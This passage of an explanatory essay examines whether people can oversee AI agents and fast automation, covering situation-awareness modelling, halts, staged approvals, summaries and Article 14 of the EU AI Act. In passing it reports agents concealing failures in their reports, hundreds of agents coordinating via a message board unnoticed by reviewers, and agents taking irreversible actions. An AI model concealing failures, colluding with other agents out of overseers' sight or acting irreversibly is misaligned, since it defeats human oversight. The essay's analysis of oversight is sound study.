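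If awareness grew at that rate, a team would settle at 50% awareness when facts lasted a little over four minutes on average. This comparison gives only a rough idea of how counting cars differs from understanding a power station, because a chance of diagnosis isn't the same as a share of facts.

Some of the model's simplifications make it too pessimistic. It treats all facts as equally important, although a driver who only has to brake can ignore most of the traffic. It also leaves out projection, Endsley's third level of situation awareness. A driver who knows that a van is gaining at 3 metres a second can work out where it will be without looking again, so her knowledge of its position lasts longer than the model predicts.

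The model is too optimistic because it treats an outdated fact as merely missing. The person still believes the outdated fact, and may steer into a lane because it was empty three seconds ago. The person's own actions also change the operation, sometimes for the worse, as at Three Mile Island. The model gives no threshold, so it can't be used to decide whether 50% is enough to act on.

The value of r is also weakly supported, because it comes only from counting cars. Lu and colleagues suggest that their model could help predict how much time a driver needs between a warning and taking control, but say it needs further verification first. They also leave open whether an exponential function is right, since some researchers prefer a power law for learning and memory. With a power law, awareness would grow more slowly in the later stages than the model assumes.

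### Stopping or slowing the operation first

The most direct remedy is to stop or slow the operation while the person learns what is happening. Bainbridge wanted plants to shut themselves down where that was simple and cheap. For AI, *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's autonomous decisions to match what human supervisors can handle.

An operation has to slow drastically for people to keep up with it. For someone with an r of 0.33 to stay 90% aware, c can't exceed 0.33 ÷ 9, or about 0.037 per second. An operation with a c of 3.3 would have to run about 90 times more slowly, and few businesses would want to run it at that pace for long. A halt is usually more practical. If the same operation stops completely, the person's awareness climbs from 9% to 90% in about seven seconds, but it falls back to near 9% within a second of restarting at the old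 speed. So a halt gives people time to make one informed decision, such as whether to restart, but it doesn't give them control of what happens afterward.

The Flash Crash suggests that a halt has to cover everything that could keep changing the situation. It also has to start quickly, because it cannot undo the losses that occur while a person notices the problem and presses a button. This is why trading limits and reactor shutdowns work automatically.

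This remedy fails where stopping is dangerous, as in an aircraft or a car on an open motorway. It can also fail for AI agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) says that emergency kill switches and rollbacks may not always be effective, because agents may act in novel situations and take irreversible actions. If an agent has already sent a payment or published a file, stopping it does not undo the harm.

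### Keeping people in practice and partly in control

Another remedy is to keep the person from having to start from nothing. Someone who has been doing part of the work already knows much of the situation, and someone who practises regularly learns the rest faster.

*From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) describes an "automation conundrum": as designers make systems more autonomous and reliable, the people overseeing them have less situation awareness and are less likely to be able to take over when necessary. Endsley's remedies include leaving part of each decision to the person and shifting tasks between person and machine as conditions change. In the 18 experiments that Onnasch and colleagues pooled, people's situation awareness and ability to take over suffered most when the automation chose the action for them, which supports leaving that choice to a person.

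In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make similar proposals for AI agents. They recommend that developers build in pauses where the user has to think. They also recommend that organisations using agents rotate the people who oversee them, train those people to recognise fatigue, and preserve their skills in the work itself. Their position paper draws on other people's research to support these measures but doesn't test whether they work.

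In the model, a person who is fully aware when she re-enters loses that advantage at the rate r + c, so with a c of 3.3 she has lost almost all of it after one second. Practice might double her learning rate r, but she would need to learn about 90 times faster to stay 90% aware. Partial control and practice can therefore help pilots, drivers and programmers, who have seconds to days, but do very little for a trader watching half-second price jumps.

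Partial control can also become a formality. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who repeatedly approve an agent's actions stop paying attention to what they are approving. They add that people don't easily switch from quick, habitual judgement to careful analysis in the middle of a task, which an overseer has to do when something goes wrong. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, cites reports from an armed conflict in which officers approved a system's proposed targets in as little as 20 seconds, mainly checking one demographic characteristic. The officers were formally in the loop, but 20 seconds would have been enough only to notice a few facts, and hardly enough to examine why the system had picked a particular person.

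### Handing over one part at a time

A person can also take over a small piece of the operation, so that she doesn't need to understand the whole. If that piece is paused while she looks at it, she doesn't have to keep up with fast changes either. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how this could work for agents that plan many actions. The software would trace which planned actions depend on which others. When one needs a person's approval, the software would hold that action and everything that depends on it, and let the rest continue. Otherwise, the paper argues, each approval would hold up the whole chain, and organisations would respond by asking for fewer approvals.

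Suppose an agent closing a company's monthly accounts tries to pay a supplier 80,000 euros. The software holds the payment and the e-mail confirming it while the agent goes on matching other invoices. An accountant takes five minutes to check the contract and the bank details, and the information she needs doesn't change in that time.

The video experiment gives some indirect support, since people learned a scene with four cars about two and a half times as fast as one with six. Waymo's remote workers also answer one narrow question about one car at a time, usually quickly.

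The remedy works only if the pieces are separate. If the agent has also used the new bank details to update the supplier's record, and other payments draw on that record, the accountant has frozen only the part the software had identified. The remedy can also fail if answers take too long. At Waymo, the workers' answers could be right while hundreds of cars waited for one. Some dangers are visible only when the pieces are viewed together. At OpenAI, a reviewer who approved or rejected a single agent's actions would have had little chance of seeing that hundreds of agents were working together.

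### Working from summaries at a slower level

One way to keep people involved in an operation that runs at machine speed is to have them work with quantities that change slowly, without trying to keep up with the fast details. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), an analysis of how AI could cause a catastrophe, argues that people don't need to review every action or understand every internal computation. Automatic checks, limits on what the system may do and extra authorisation for serious steps can keep the important activity within what people can assess. The programs then work at their own speed within limits that people set beforehand, when they had time to think.

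In the model, this means choosing facts with a small c. The A330 crews who lost their airspeed readings did something similar when they held the nose steady and watched their altitude, without knowing why the speeds were wrong. After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could act on a few symptoms. In both cases, people had already worked out, by engineering analysis or long experience, which few quantities were enough to keep the system safe.

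Nobody knows yet what those quantities are for a large group of AI agents. The agent's own plan is a poor candidate, though an obvious one. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite evidence that agents can conceal failures in their reports. Even an accurate summary can leave out the important part. OpenAI's responders correctly traced the first alert to a test of the company's own models, but their explanation didn't include the message board.

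A summary can itself change at machine speed. Knight Capital's total position was a good summary, but it passed the firm's $2 million limit in about a second. In such cases, only an automatic limit is fast enough, and people can only set it and decide when to lift it.

### Using software to catch up

Software can also shorten the time a person needs to understand the situation. Mitchell and colleagues want interfaces that help overseers regain situation awareness during and after an agent's run. Some evidence suggests that such help works. In the shuttle-bus experiment by Schrank and colleagues, marking other road users on the screen reduced collisions. METR and Hugging Face both used AI to get through the records of the July attack quickly.

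AI summaries are harder to check than better displays, however. A box around a cyclist helps a person see something already on the screen, so she can notice if the box is in the wrong place. An AI summary replaces thousands of pages that she will never read, and she can't tell from the summary whether it is wrong. She now relies on a second machine that is as hard for her to oversee as the first. METR's investigators found invented differences and missing data in their agents' analyses, but they had days to look. Endsley (2023) argues in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* that Bainbridge's warnings still apply to AI and that AI adds new problems, such as people's trouble understanding these systems and seeing their limitations.

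Depending on another machine can be reasonable. Pilots rely on altimeters without checking them by hand because engineers have tested altimeters for decades and know how they fail, and because an aircraft carries several. The nearest equivalent for AI summaries would be to test them beforehand on incidents that investigators have already reconstructed, and to use different models for the work and the summary. METR lacked that separation, because the model that analysed the attack had also taken part in it.

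Even with very good software, a person would still need seconds to understand a one-sentence summary and decide what to do about it. Such software could therefore shorten a takeover from hours to minutes much more plausibly than from seconds to milliseconds.

### Whether better design is enough

Some researchers think people would struggle to oversee automation even at slower speeds. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms in government, such as those that score how risky it is to release a defendant. He concludes that people are unable to do what these policies require. He argues that the policies therefore create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty algorithms. He doubts that training or better design will solve this. Before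 an agency adopts an algorithm, he would require it to justify using one at all, show evidence that any human oversight works, and submit the justification and evidence to public review.

In a policy brief on the EU's AI Act, Walter (2023) argues for using human monitors only where they have been shown to prevent harm in the given case. He cites an online experiment by Biermann and colleagues in which participants failed to identify and improve an algorithm's incorrect recommendations.

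None of this research is about machine speed. The officials in Green's survey usually had minutes or longer for each decision, so his evidence casts doubt on whether halting an operation is enough. A person may have plenty of time and still agree with the machine. But it is hard to judge whether one risk score is slightly too high, and people get little feedback on it. Noticing that a trading program has bought billions of dollars of shares is much easier. Green's findings therefore probably apply more to routine approval than to emergency stops.

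Endsley reaches a more hopeful conclusion about the same problem in *Situation Awareness and the Future of Automation*. She expects cooperation between people and autonomous systems to be critical for most applications, and says that the interface and the division of work must be carefully designed to keep people aware and their workload manageable. Much of the research behind this view comes from cockpits, control rooms and vehicles, where an operator has at least a few seconds to respond. Design can make a large difference there by helping people learn faster or start from a better position. When an operation changes a hundred times faster than people learn, design can compensate only by slowing the operation down or giving people something slower to watch.

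So the two camps disagree less about machine speed than about ordinary oversight. Walter's condition can be used to settle individual cases, and the nuclear industry already applies a similar one when licensed crews must show in a simulator that they can act within the time available.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will soon require human oversight of many AI systems. Article 14 of the AI Act covers systems that the act classes as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text now in force. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The people who do so must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

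- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it to a halt in a safe state

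Only the stop button is much use at machine speed, because a person can press it without understanding what has gone wrong. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* argues that reviewers have real control only if they have good evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to step in and some way to affect what happens. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers all of these except time. A provider could argue that a system complies even if it acts on an output in one second and the overseer needs ten minutes to interpret that output. A regulator could reply that nobody can "effectively" oversee such a system. The technical standards that might settle the question are late.

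Lawyers have other criticisms of the EU's AI Act. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias will be hard to enforce, and that by focusing on providers, the act neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. *AI Agents Under EU Law* reports Fink's warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures they had no realistic chance of preventing.

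Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026 for the uses of AI listed in the act's Annex III, such as hiring and biometric identification. Six days before that, on 27 July, an amending law came into force, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) records. Lawmakers explained the delay partly by the missing standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

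| High-risk systems | Article 14 applies from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before those dates | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The amending law also takes machinery out of the full high-risk regime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* requires the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the separate machinery law. Cars and aircraft also have their own safety laws, and Annex III lists neither share trading nor programming. Article 14 will therefore not directly govern most of the operations that people have had trouble re-entering.

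Article 14 does make an operation wait for people in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can lift this requirement for police, border control, migration and asylum authorities.
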